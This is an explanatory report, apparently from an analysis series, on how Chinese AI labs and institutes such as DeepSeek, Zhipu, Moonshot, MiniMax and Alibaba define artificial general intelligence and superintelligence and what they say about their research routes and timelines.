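# How Chinese AI labs and research institutes conceive AGI and when they expect it

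## What do Chinese speakers mean by AGI, and who is speaking?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Several Chinese companies and research institutes say they are trying to build it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States. The Chinese organizations disagree about what AGI is, whether larger versions of today's AI models will reach it, and when it will arrive. Some of the disagreement is about technology, and some comes from the Chinese term, which has two meanings.

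The standard Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* (通用) means "general" or "for general use", as in a spare part that fits several machines, and its opposite is *zhuanyong* (专用), "for a special use". The full term can therefore naturally be translated as "general-purpose AI", which arguably already describes a chatbot that writes letters, computer code and recipes. When the term is used for AGI, "general" means general in the way a human mind is. Yan distinguishes the same two senses in *论通用人工智能之"通"* ("On the 'general' in general AI"), where "general" can mean either that AI is not confined to one field or that it resembles human intelligence.

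Translators render the Chinese term for AGI as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context, according to Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The choice can mislead English readers. For example, an essay by Zhu Song-Chun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, appeared in English as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence is not Merely About Tech*, which suggests versatile software. But in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay on how Chinese officials and technologists use the term, Chan (2026) writes that Zhu's institute exists to pursue AGI by brain-inspired methods.

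### The Politburo's sentence and Alibaba's definition

The best-known official use of the term dates from 28 April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member decision-making body, met under Xi Jinping to discuss the economy. One sentence of the published readout called for giving weight to the development of 通用人工智能, building an environment for innovation, and guarding against risks. Heide notes that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted the technology. The next day, the state news agency Xinhua translated the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" in *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023).

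China's leaders had either endorsed building machines that match people (the human-level reading) or told officials to support the kind of model that ChatGPT had made famous five months before (the general-purpose reading). The surrounding text favours the general-purpose reading. In Xinhua's fuller English version, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the sentence appears in a paragraph on modernising industry, directly after electric vehicles, chargers, energy storage and power grids.

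Later that year *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran an article whose title, 重视通用人工智能发展 ("Attach importance to the development of general AI"), repeats the Politburo's words. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that party media often clarify a large policy announcement after it is made. The article, quoted by Chan, contrasts specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can do only specific tasks with a particular set of algorithms, with general AI (通用人工智能). General AI takes in and combines text, images and speech, and handles a new task by recalling related experience and applying what it knows. ChinaTalk and Chan both conclude that the leadership meant general-purpose AI.

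They are probably right about the emphasis. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) describes a *People's Daily* commentary of 26 June 2023, probably the same article, and the uses it lists are office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology. But the *People's Daily* definition also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can generalise "like a person" (像人一样). Chinese engineers had already used "strong AI" for something much more ambitious. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has 强人工智能 in its Chinese title where the English has AGI, and it counts uncontrollable autonomous consciousness among the dangers. So the *People's Daily* definition does not exclude human-level AI, but it sets no level of performance that a system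 must reach to count. Neither does the definition that Heide takes from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which requires "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" without saying how much of each.

Later official usage is even closer to the general-purpose reading. On 23 May 2023 the Beijing city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, which China Justice Observer summarises as covering shared computing power, open training data, large models, and applications in government services and medicine. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described involved data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors, which ChinaTalk calls a rounding error next to American clusters. CCID (2025), a slide deck from a state electronics-industry institute,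 treats 通用人工智能 as an existing industry and illustrates its growth with market figures for language models. An editor's note in Global Times (2024) calls 2023 "year one" of 通用人工智能 (通用人工智能元年), by which the editor plainly meant that large models had arrived, not human-level AI. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of domestic chips and software, scientific research and risk, according to the state-media summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Chan observes that he did not mention AGI.

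Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), defined AGI much less ambiguously in a speech in autumn 2025, as an intelligent system "possessing humans' general cognitive ability" (具备人类通用认知能力). Here 通用 ("general") describes human cognition, whereas in *People's Daily* it described the range of jobs a machine can do. Wu placed artificial superintelligence, or ASI (超级人工智能), beyond AGI, as a system that surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. Readers can't assume that the Politburo's sentence uses AGI in Wu's sense.

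A speaker's wording often shows which meaning of AGI they intend. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, in remarks quoted by Chan, all use the English abbreviation "AGI" in Chinese sentences, while the official documents use the Chinese term, 通用人工智能. Another sign is the qualifier "true" (真正的) before the Chinese term, which would be unnecessary if any versatile chatbot counted. Neither sign is reliable alone. Zhu's institute, for example, has the Chinese term in its name but aims at human-like intelligence.

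### The organisations

The start-ups speak of AGI most freely. DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, makes large language models that others can download. According to ChinaTalk, its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was its only source of money in early 2025. Zhipu makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad, as in CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026). Tang Jie founded it, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and further investment from state-led funds in March 2025. Moonshot AI, led by Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi chatbot and models, and had received about $1 billion from Alibaba by then. MiniMax, led by Yan Junjie, works on models that handle text, sound and video together. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.

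The large platform companies can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba, whose main businesses are online retail and cloud computing, makes the Qwen models. Early in 2025 it committed more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business. It makes the Hunyuan models, and its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, has publicly doubted that anyone yet knows how to reach AGI. Alibaba also holds stakes in companies that compete with its own models, so the platforms and start-ups are not entirely separate groups.

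Public money supports the institutes, two of which have confusingly similar English names. Zhu Song-Chun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI, 北京通用人工智能研究院) after a career at the University of California, Los Angeles. It designs agents meant to learn many tasks from little data. According to Zhang (2025), Zhu is also a member of China's national political advisory body, where in 2024 he called AGI the commanding height of global technological competition. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院) builds and tests large models. In a commentary on AI governance, BAAI (2023) described itself as a "new-type research and development institution" and committed itself to open source.

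Shanghai AI Laboratory makes models and research tools, including an open platform for training robots in simulation. Its director, Zhou Bowen, told a conference in July 2024 that he hoped to reach AGI by merging general and specialised models (Zheng, 2024). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, has many institutes and no single position on AGI. In an interview published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the academy's Institute of Automation argued for putting safety first. Li Guojie of the academy's Institute of Computing Technology writes mainly about the limits of present methods.

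These people speak for different purposes. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general AI"), Liu separates technical, promotional and humanistic talk about AGI. Liu complains that technical talk has no agreed definition or measure, and finds that promotional talk exaggerates. A founder on a podcast often mixes the technical and the promotional, with investors and possible recruits among the listeners. That is a reason to check how the speaker defines AGI before giving a remark much weight.

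### The technical terms

Most of these companies build large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers train in stages. In *pre-training*, the model reads an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece, and training adjusts its parameters slightly after each error. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers or actions that receive scores, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向* ("The present state and future directions of ChatGPT and generative AI"), name pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback among three key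 techniques behind ChatGPT. The third is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the user's request without changing its parameters.

A *scaling law* (规模定律) is the measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as its size, its training data and its *compute* (the computing power used in training) grow together. People often also use the term for the further belief that a low enough error would amount to AGI, as Chan does when he describes the convictions of American technology leaders. In China the pattern itself is also in question. Li (2025) discusses whether it has hit a ceiling in *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*.

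*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI improves the process that produces its successors and that the gains carry forward into the next round. A model that helps a programmer write code faster meets this definition only if the help produces a better model, which then helps more. Chinese speakers tend to say "self-iteration" (自我迭代), a looser term that can cover anything from a model revising its own output to full recursive self-improvement.

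An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most Chinese companies prefer the term "open source", which often overstates what a release contains, because the developer may keep the training data and methods private.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chan traces part of the reasoning to a fear in Washington that whichever country reached AGI first would upset the balance of power. The controls soon affected Chinese plans. One of the Beijing city documents of spring 2023 called the need for computing power "urgent" (紧迫), and Heide connects the shortage with the controls. A Chinese developer who says that progress will be slow may doubt the method or may simply lack chips, and these reasons imply very different timelines for AGI.

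### Goals, definitions, dates and catching up

Short reports in English often fail to distinguish four sorts of statement about AGI. One is a *goal*, a statement of what an organisation wants. "Our destination is AGI" (我们目的地是AGI), Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview. The sentence includes no date and no test for whether AGI has been reached, so someone can hold this goal and expect to work on it for a lifetime.

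The same speaker's *definition* of AGI can change. Early in 2025, some months before his speech on superintelligence, Eddie Wu described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He said it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's economic output. He framed this definition in economic terms but did not explain how to count capabilities. His later definition, human-level general cognition, includes no percentage. A system might meet either definition years before the other, so a date predicted for one can't simply be applied to the other.

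A *dated forecast* names a year, a range or a probability for reaching a defined level. For example, *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends"), from AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts true AGI perhaps ten or even twenty years away. Chan mentions a senior DeepSeek researcher's 2025 warning that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years, but that is a forecast about jobs. It could come true before AGI or well after it, depending on how AGI is defined. Wu's remark that the industry sees AGI as a certainty is not a dated forecast either, because it gives no timeframe.

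A *forecast of catching up* concerns China's position relative to the United States. At the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent argued that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once somebody has validated it, citing electric vehicles and manufacturing as precedents. His argument assumes that somebody else may have to go first. Yang Qiang, another speaker, made a similar argument from the history of the internet. Both could be right even if AGI is still thirty years away.

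Chinese targets for 2030 can be mistaken for AGI forecasts. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Both statements are about national rank, and neither gives a date for AGI.

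## What do DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax say they are building?

All four start-ups say they are building AGI, but some have explained what they mean by it in much more detail than others. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek set out his thinking at length in 2023, 2024 and 2026, moving from a conjecture about language to a claim about learning. A vice-president of MiniMax has defined AGI and given a five-level scale. Tang Jie of Zhipu and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot have named AGI as the goal in short statements that do not define it.

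### DeepSeek's first bets

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, announced DeepSeek in May 2023 as a company that would make "real human-level artificial intelligence". Liang explained the plan that month to the journalist Yu Lili, in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). He conjectured that human thinking may be a process in language, so that what feels like thinking is really "weaving language in your head". If so, human-like AGI could grow out of an LLM. Liang called LLMs "probably a necessary step" and said that models with vision would follow. An obvious objection is that people recognise faces and park cars without putting anything into words. Liang offered the conjecture as something to test, and said that finding out whether it was true excited him most.

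When Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, language had become one of three bets: mathematics and code, multimodality (work with images and sound as well as text), and natural language. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang says that even his own staff had not agreed on a roadmap. Mathematics and code appealed to him because, like the board game Go, they are closed systems in which a machine can check the result. Reinforcement learning on such problems needs no human marking, and Liang thought a model could teach itself to a high level of intelligence this way. Most human work can't be checked like this. Nobody can run a lesson plan to see whether it is correct, for example, and it was unclear how far skill at mathematics would carry over to such work. Liang allowed that AGI might also require multimodality and contact with the real human world.

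Liang also bet on model design. Many Chinese companies at the time copied the structure of Meta's Llama model, which he thought reasonable for anyone who wanted a product quickly. DeepSeek wanted AGI and had limited resources, so it looked for more efficient structures. An LLM keeps a record in memory of the text it has processed, and its *attention* mechanism uses that record at each step. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record, which by Yu's figures then takes 5–13% of the memory that the common design needs. Its mixture-of-experts design divides a model into many small networks and activates only a few for each piece of text.

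Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to model structure and training, and another to poor use of data. Efficiency was part of his route to AGI because each saving lets a company with few chips train a larger model.

### What Liang told investors in 2026

Liang gave his fullest account of AGI in a four-hour online meeting with investors, when DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May 2026. The round came to 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), which despite its title translates only selected questions and answers.

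A Chinese transcript leaked in late July, but Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site that carries it, warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. It is probably genuine. Two months earlier, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put AGI research ahead of commercialisation. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also says he was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round. The exact wording is less reliable, because the text is full of garbled names and broken sentences typical of automatic speech recognition.

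In the transcript, Liang says that people define AGI differently and that this need not stop DeepSeek from aiming at it. At a minimum, he says, it "has to be able to keep learning" (得能够持续学习). When an investor asks what he would first want a self-improving system to do, he answers that an AGI without a body should develop the next version of the model, and an AGI with a body the next robot. A system could learn an office job in a couple of months and still be unable to design a better AI model, but Liang expects continual learning to lead to self-improvement.

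Liang explains the missing ability by comparing a model with a new employee. He says today's AI already does better than people when it is given a clearly described problem, the full background and complete instructions. But at work nobody provides the full background. A new employee spends two months learning how the company runs, and after that a manager can just say "call Xiao Wang over". An AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and how to approach him. Nobody can write all of this down for every task, so the AI can't replace the employee. The technical reason is that a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and in-context learning doesn't change them. *Continual learning* (持续学习), as Liang uses the term, would let a model keep learning over a long period, as a person does.

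With this gap in mind, Liang describes the field's past and future as a series of steps, each of which builds on the earlier ones and has a ceiling. Language models came first. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. He says chain of thought took models past the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming but fell short of AGI. He expects agents to reach their own ceiling without being able to replace an employee. Continual learning comes next, then models that develop their own successors, and last *embodied intelligence*, meaning AI that acts in the physical world and could do housework or look after the old. He puts robots last because he wants the easiest route, and a model that can do research could take over the gruelling work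 of building robot intelligence by hand.

Liang is definite about the order of the steps, but he tells investors that nobody in the world has found a way of doing continual learning that really works. He says DeepSeek has promising ideas but has not got any of them to work. He also doesn't show that continual learning is the last thing missing. The comparison with an employee is good evidence that an AI which can't learn on the job is much less useful than one which can, but a new employee also arrives with judgement. One investor mentioned the role of taste and intuition in choosing research directions and asked whether they would still matter. Liang replied that AI has no shortage of either, as its essays show, but writing a decent essay is weak evidence that an AI can pick a good research problem.

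Liang was probably talking about robots in a passage where he seems to say that "general intelligence" (通用智能) will be easy once continual learning works. That wording appears in both the Chinese text and The Low Down's translation and would put AGI just one breakthrough away, but the software probably got the word wrong. Liang goes on to describe building this intelligence by hand as tiring, bitter work that takes a lot of data and labour. He had said almost the same of embodied intelligence (具身智能) earlier in the meeting, and embodied intelligence also comes later on his staircase.

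DeepSeek's choice of research follows from the staircase. Liang says the company works only on the main line (主线) towards intelligence. He leaves out 3D graphics, video generation and, for now, world models, a loose term for systems that learn how their surroundings behave. He thinks none of these currently affects how intelligent a model can become. He says that video generation is a good business and that everyone felt obliged to do it when OpenAI's Sora appeared, but that the smaller companies later dropped it.

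DeepSeek now gives even multimodality a lower priority. In 2024 it was one of three bets on AGI, but in 2026 Liang calls it a component, like search. He says it matters for consumer products and will be included in later versions of DeepSeek's V4 model. He argues that a model without sight can't do certain tasks, but that this doesn't invalidate its learning method, so researchers can find the method first and add sight later.

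Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, which means preparing the high-quality examples from which models learn, and that solving AI at the present stage depends on this work. DeepSeek prioritises coding agents over other agents because they can do so many other jobs. Its researchers also spend time discussing continual learning. Liang compares such research to a lucky dip (摸奖) because anyone can try it, it takes few chips and no permanent team, and nobody knows who will succeed.

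The investor who prompted that remark had asked how to divide researchers between continual learning and a more certain target, which appears in the transcript as "Office" and "MIS". The Low Down reads "MIS" as Miles, a training framework. The names are more likely to be Opus and Mythos, both Anthropic models, because the investor speaks of catching up with them and Liang calls only the first a fairly certain target. If so, DeepSeek is using most of its chips to catch up with American models, while the problem Liang thinks stands between those models and AGI needs ideas more than equipment.

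### Why research comes first and the models are open

Since 2023, Liang has defended putting research before products, though his reasons have changed. He told Yu that year that a company could replicate existing models cheaply from public papers, while research required many more experiments and cost much more. Venture capitalists wanted to commercialise and get their money out. Asked for a business case, he said he probably couldn't find one, because basic research "is not profitable" and recovers very little of its cost.

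In 2024 Liang gave a national reason. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from applications while others did the inventing. In his view, the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people spoke of, and China would remain a follower until that gap closed.

By 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was making a commercial case to investors. He told them that AI changes so fast that time spent planning products in any of the previous three years would have been wasted. When users flooded to DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, he chose not to compete with ByteDance for them because he saw them as a small gain compared with a larger one later. He treats the chatbot and the paid service for developers as by-products of AGI research that need few staff. The goal of AGI also helps him hold a team together,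 and he calls a stable team the company's one core interest. He prefers that company-wide work take no more than half of anyone's time, and staff choose what to do with the rest.

Liang also wants revenue. He says DeepSeek has to survive as a company, and could do so by selling access to its models if the technology stopped advancing. He was pitching to investors, who most needed to believe his claim that research will be the most profitable course. But he also put research first in 2023, when he told a journalist that there was no commercial reason to do so, which makes it easier to believe that he means it.

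His case for releasing the models changed in a similar way. In 2023 he wanted small developers to have cheap access so that a few companies didn't monopolise the technology. In 2024 he argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily against a disruptive technology. He saw DeepSeek's lasting asset as a team that could keep inventing, and he argued that publishing its work earned respect and attracted people.

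In 2026 Liang argued that if AI comes to account for, say, a tenth of economic output, no single company will be able to keep it all. A company that wants 5% of world output will lose to a rival content with 1%, which will lose to one content with even less, until one takes too little to survive. DeepSeek therefore limits its prices. It aims to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, which he equates with a sixfold profit. Anyone may download the same model and sell access to it, but he claims they can't make money at DeepSeek's price because they can't run the model as cheaply. If DeepSeek charged enough to make a hundredfold profit, they could easily undercut it.

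So DeepSeek loses little by releasing its models openly as long as it can run them for less money than others can. If a large cloud company matched its efficiency, DeepSeek would lose more, and Liang's commitment would depend on his other reasons. In 2024 he said flatly that DeepSeek would not go closed. In 2026 he said that it would go on releasing models and that its strongest ones "may also" be open (可能也是会开源的).

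### DeepSeek's 2026 hiring plan

On 25 June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the size of every department. (The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist* gives the date as 15 June, but news reports at the time agree on the 25th.) etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek展開大規模招聘，擬將所有部門人手擴充至少一倍* (2026) reports 33 openings in Beijing and Hangzhou, ranging from deep-learning research and core AI systems to operations, products and data strategy. One post was open to people of any academic background who had "extraordinary" ability and wanted to help create AGI.

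DeepSeek told applicants that humanity was "on the eve of AGI" (AGI的前夜) and that new staff would become a "driving force" in its development, as translated in Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. Yicai defines AGI as AI that can match or surpass human cognitive abilities, while Semafor, reporting the same plan, defines it as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Liang had given investors a definition different from both five weeks earlier, when he also said that nobody knew how to make continual learning work. That statement is hard to reconcile with "on the eve", which is better read as recruitment copy than as a forecast.

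In its next round of hiring, in September, DeepSeek opened about 150 jobs for engineers with two to ten years of experience and none for AI researchers, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. In 2023, by contrast, Liang had filled his core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and said that experience mattered less than ability. The same article puts DeepSeek's core team at about 150 in early 2025 and its total staff at more than 300 by the time it released V4.

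Commentators in Global Times see DeepSeek turning from a research group into an industrial supplier. The Strategist had already drawn a similar conclusion from the June job listings, though it also saw heavier investment in frontier models. This view is partly right, but some of the September job posts are for DeepSeek's research platform and for the computing systems in which agents run, and a company that trains agents at scale needs both. In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that the team was still growing rapidly.

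### Zhipu and Moonshot

Tang Jie's stated goal for Zhipu goes beyond human-level AI. In remarks ChinaTalk quoted in early 2025, he says the company is conducting AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment". *Superalignment* is the problem of keeping an AI to human intentions once it is more capable than the people supervising it. Human scoring no longer works at that point if nobody can follow the AI's answers well enough to judge them. Anyone working on this problem must think it at least possible that AI will surpass human level, so Tang seems to treat AGI as a stage on the way to something stronger, which developers must also learn to control.

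Tang's research approach is more conventional. He wants to "plan for AGI based on large models", which means building on the technology that Zhipu already sells. He also states an "aim to lead the world". Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on AGI, according to Semafor.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", in another remark that ChinaTalk quotes. This is a strict priority for a company that also runs a popular chatbot. In it, Yang does not predict when AGI will arrive, give a test for it, or name an ability that AI still lacks.

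Both men gave keynote speeches at the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhipu co-hosted the summit soon after going public, so it evidently did not expect a conference with AGI in its name to put off shareholders.

### MiniMax and the generalised Turing test

MiniMax defines AGI as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests", a definition it claims to have held since it was founded in early 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT. Xue (2026), a vice-president of the company, gave the definition in a talk to the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University, which published an edited recording that he had not reviewed. In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Xue extends the test to everything people use to interact,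 including pictures, video and sound.

If AGI has to pass for human in every medium, a developer needs models for every medium, and MiniMax says it has built language, video and audio models from the start. Xue adds that human intelligence includes creativity and imagination as well as reasoning, and he counts all of these as parts of AGI. There is also a business reason to build a general model, which can serve everyone unchanged, whereas earlier AI companies had to build a new model for each customer or task. Xue compares such a model to Coca-Cola, with the advantage that it doesn't have to be shipped.

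He divides progress into five levels:

- **L1:** the model can chat and answer simple questions, as ChatGPT did at its launch.
- **L2:** it reasons through a problem before answering, which Xue dates to 2025.
- **L3:** it works as an agent, making a plan and delivering a finished result.
- **L4:** it innovates.
- **L5:** it can act as the chief executive of a group and run a complex organisation.

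Xue thinks that models are very close to L3 in coding and will soon follow in other office work. They still lack the last two abilities on the scale, having new ideas and then organising others. The scale MiniMax uses has the same five steps as one OpenAI drew up in 2024.

The scale and the definition don't fit together very well. Most people could not run a large corporation, so a system could pass for human in every medium and still be far below L5. Another could reach L4 by inventing things in a laboratory, yet be recognised as a machine within a minute on a video call. Xue doesn't say at which level a model would pass the generalised test. He says that MiniMax's mission is "not to become a super-intelligent machine or system" but to share the benefits of AI with everyone, and the company's slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone" (每个人的智能). But a model at L5 would do a very hard job better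 than nearly any individual.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, according to ChinaTalk. The Long march was the Red Army's year-long retreat across China in 1934 and 1935, which most of those who set out did not finish. The comparison implies that the effort to build AGI will be hard and will eventually succeed, but it doesn't indicate when.

### Where the four conflict

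| Company and speaker | What it calls AGI | What is still missing | Research bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng, 2026 (Gelonghui) | At minimum, AI that keeps learning; in use, AI that develops its own successor | Continual learning | Text, code and agents first, then continual learning; robots last; no video generation |
| Zhipu: Tang Jie, by early 2025 (ChinaTalk) | No definition in the quoted remarks; research extends to superintelligence | By implication, a way to control AI more capable than people | Large models as the base, with work on superalignment |
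| Moonshot: Yang Zhilin, by early 2025 (ChinaTalk) | No definition in the quoted remark; the one meaningful task of the decade | Not stated there | AGI ahead of other aims |
| MiniMax: Mars Xue, 2026 (Xue) | An agent that passes a Turing test in every medium | Innovation (L4) and running organisations (L5) | Language, video and audio models together |

The labs disagree most sharply about video. Liang says that generating it has nothing to do with how intelligent a model can become, while MiniMax considers it part of AGI. Xue says that people judged image generators by resolution and beauty until Google's Nano Banana turned out to understand the objects and words in a picture, and ordinary users began making presentation slides with it. This example shows that a more intelligent model makes better pictures. To refute Liang, MiniMax would need to show that learning to make pictures or video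 makes a model better at reasoning, and Xue offers no such result. Liang offers no experiment either, only the observation that small companies gave up on video, which they may have done because it was expensive.

This dispute is partly about how to define AGI. If AGI must pass for a person on a video call, it needs video, but if it must write its own successor, text and code may be enough. The companies could therefore each claim to have reached AGI with quite different systems, and reject each other's claims.

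Their disagreement about learning is more substantial because it concerns what will happen next. Xue's scale goes from agents straight to innovation, with no separate step for continual learning. He expects each model to help build a better one, and says this began in coding at the end of 2025. Liang also wants his models to help build their successors, but he thinks agents will reach a ceiling before they can replace an employee, and that faster work on the same kind of model won't remove that ceiling. If Liang is right, MiniMax's progress should stall somewhere between L3 and L4. Continual learning is less essential than he believes if agents start doing original research without retaining what they learn from week to week.

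The labs also differ on controlling the finished system. Tang names superalignment as a research subject. ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors, and DeepSeek's stated mission in 2024, to unravel the mystery of AGI "with curiosity", did not mention safety. Liang also wants to publish his models. If DeepSeek released the weights of a model that could develop its own successor, anyone with enough chips to run it would have that ability, and DeepSeek could not take it back.

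## Why did Alibaba name superintelligence as its goal, and how do Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu differ?

Eddie Wu named superintelligence as Alibaba's goal on 24 September 2025, in his keynote at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. Seven months earlier he had told investors that the goal was AGI. In the speech he described three stages leading from today's models to machines that surpass people, and concluded that the world would need vast cloud computing centres of the kind Alibaba builds. The early stages are based on things AI could already do in 2025. The last is a prediction, but his conclusion about cloud computing hardly depends on superintelligence.

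### The three stages

Wu said that in three years AI had gone from high-school level to PhD level and won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He added that the use of AI, measured in tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes), was doubling every two to three months. He concluded that AGI "now appears inevitable" and called it a beginning, because AI would go on to ASI. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work, and ASI to create "super scientists" and "super engineers" who could solve unsolved problems in fields such as medicine, materials and energy.

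| Stage | What the AI learns from | What it can do | What takes it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence, or "learning from humans" | The text of the internet | Converse, answer questions, reason in several steps | Using tools |
| Autonomous action, or "assisting humans" | Still mostly knowledge that people have summarised | Break a goal set by people into steps and carry them out | Raw data from the physical world, and the ability to retrain itself |
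| Self-iteration, or "surpassing humans" | Raw data and the results of its own actions | Improve itself until it exceeds human ability | Nothing further: this is early ASI |

Wu placed the industry in the second stage. A language model only produces text, but it can use tools, in Wu's sense, by writing instructions that make another program check warehouse stock or book a delivery. He emphasised coding because an agent that can write programs can make tools it lacks. He said that agents in 2025 mostly handled short, standardised tasks, and that better coding was a necessary step towards AGI.

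This scheme has no separate stage for AGI. If the industry is in the second stage and still on the path to AGI, then AGI must come later in that stage or in the third. Wu was sure that AGI would come but didn't say in which stage.

Wu explained the need for raw data with an example from the car industry. A chief executive planning next year's model relies on customer surveys and internal meetings, so an AI helping with the plan would have only what people have already summarised. Wu said an AI with direct access to all the vehicles' data could design a far better car than any number of meetings would produce. He compared this with self-driving software, which used to follow rules that engineers wrote and now learns directly from the car's sensor data.

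The other requirement of the third stage is self-learning. Wu expected models to build their own training systems, improve their data flows and redesign their own structure. Each interaction would also adjust their parameters slightly, so that they kept learning from their work. After many such cycles, they would surpass people, and technological progress would become unimaginably fast.

### Which steps rest on evidence

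The evidence is best for the first stage. AI had improved very quickly at difficult examinations, and anyone could try a chatbot. But Wu also said that progress had been fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people define all the knowledge in these fields and set it down in text. That explanation weakens his claim that AGI is inevitable. Most work isn't like this, and Wu himself thought that AI lacked the data to do much of it well, so a gold medal in mathematics is rather poor evidence of how soon a model could run a factory.

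He was right that the second stage had begun. But his claim that agents with autonomous coding could in theory solve infinitely complex problems doesn't follow from their ability to do short tasks. Although a program can process any information an agent has, it can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded or decide what a customer ought to want.

His case for the third stage consists of two analogies and a forecast. Data from a car shows how people drive the car they own, which may not reveal much about what they would pay for next year. Self-driving software does benefit from raw sensor data, but it typically learns from recordings of human drivers, so its success doesn't show that raw data can make a machine better than humans. Software has surpassed humans at Go, where every game ends in a clear score, but a car design's success in the market isn't known until years later.

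Self-learning is harder still. Wu described a constant adjustment of parameters, which Liang Wenfeng calls continual learning and thinks nobody has yet made work. Wu expected it to arrive once AI had entered enough workplaces, and he may be right, but he didn't name a method for achieving it.

KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) likens Wu's stages to an earlier Google DeepMind framework with six levels, the last of which is "superhuman". DeepMind's levels are based on how an AI performs compared with skilled adults, whereas Wu's stages describe how an AI learns and what it does, without a threshold for when each stage ends.

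### From superintelligence to the cloud

After the three stages, Wu offered two "judgments" about computing. One was that large models would be the next operating system, taking the place of software such as Windows that sits between a computer's hardware and the programs people use. Users would say what they wanted in ordinary language, and the model would find or write the software and run it. Agents would replace most commercial programs, and the text a model can process at once would serve as its memory.

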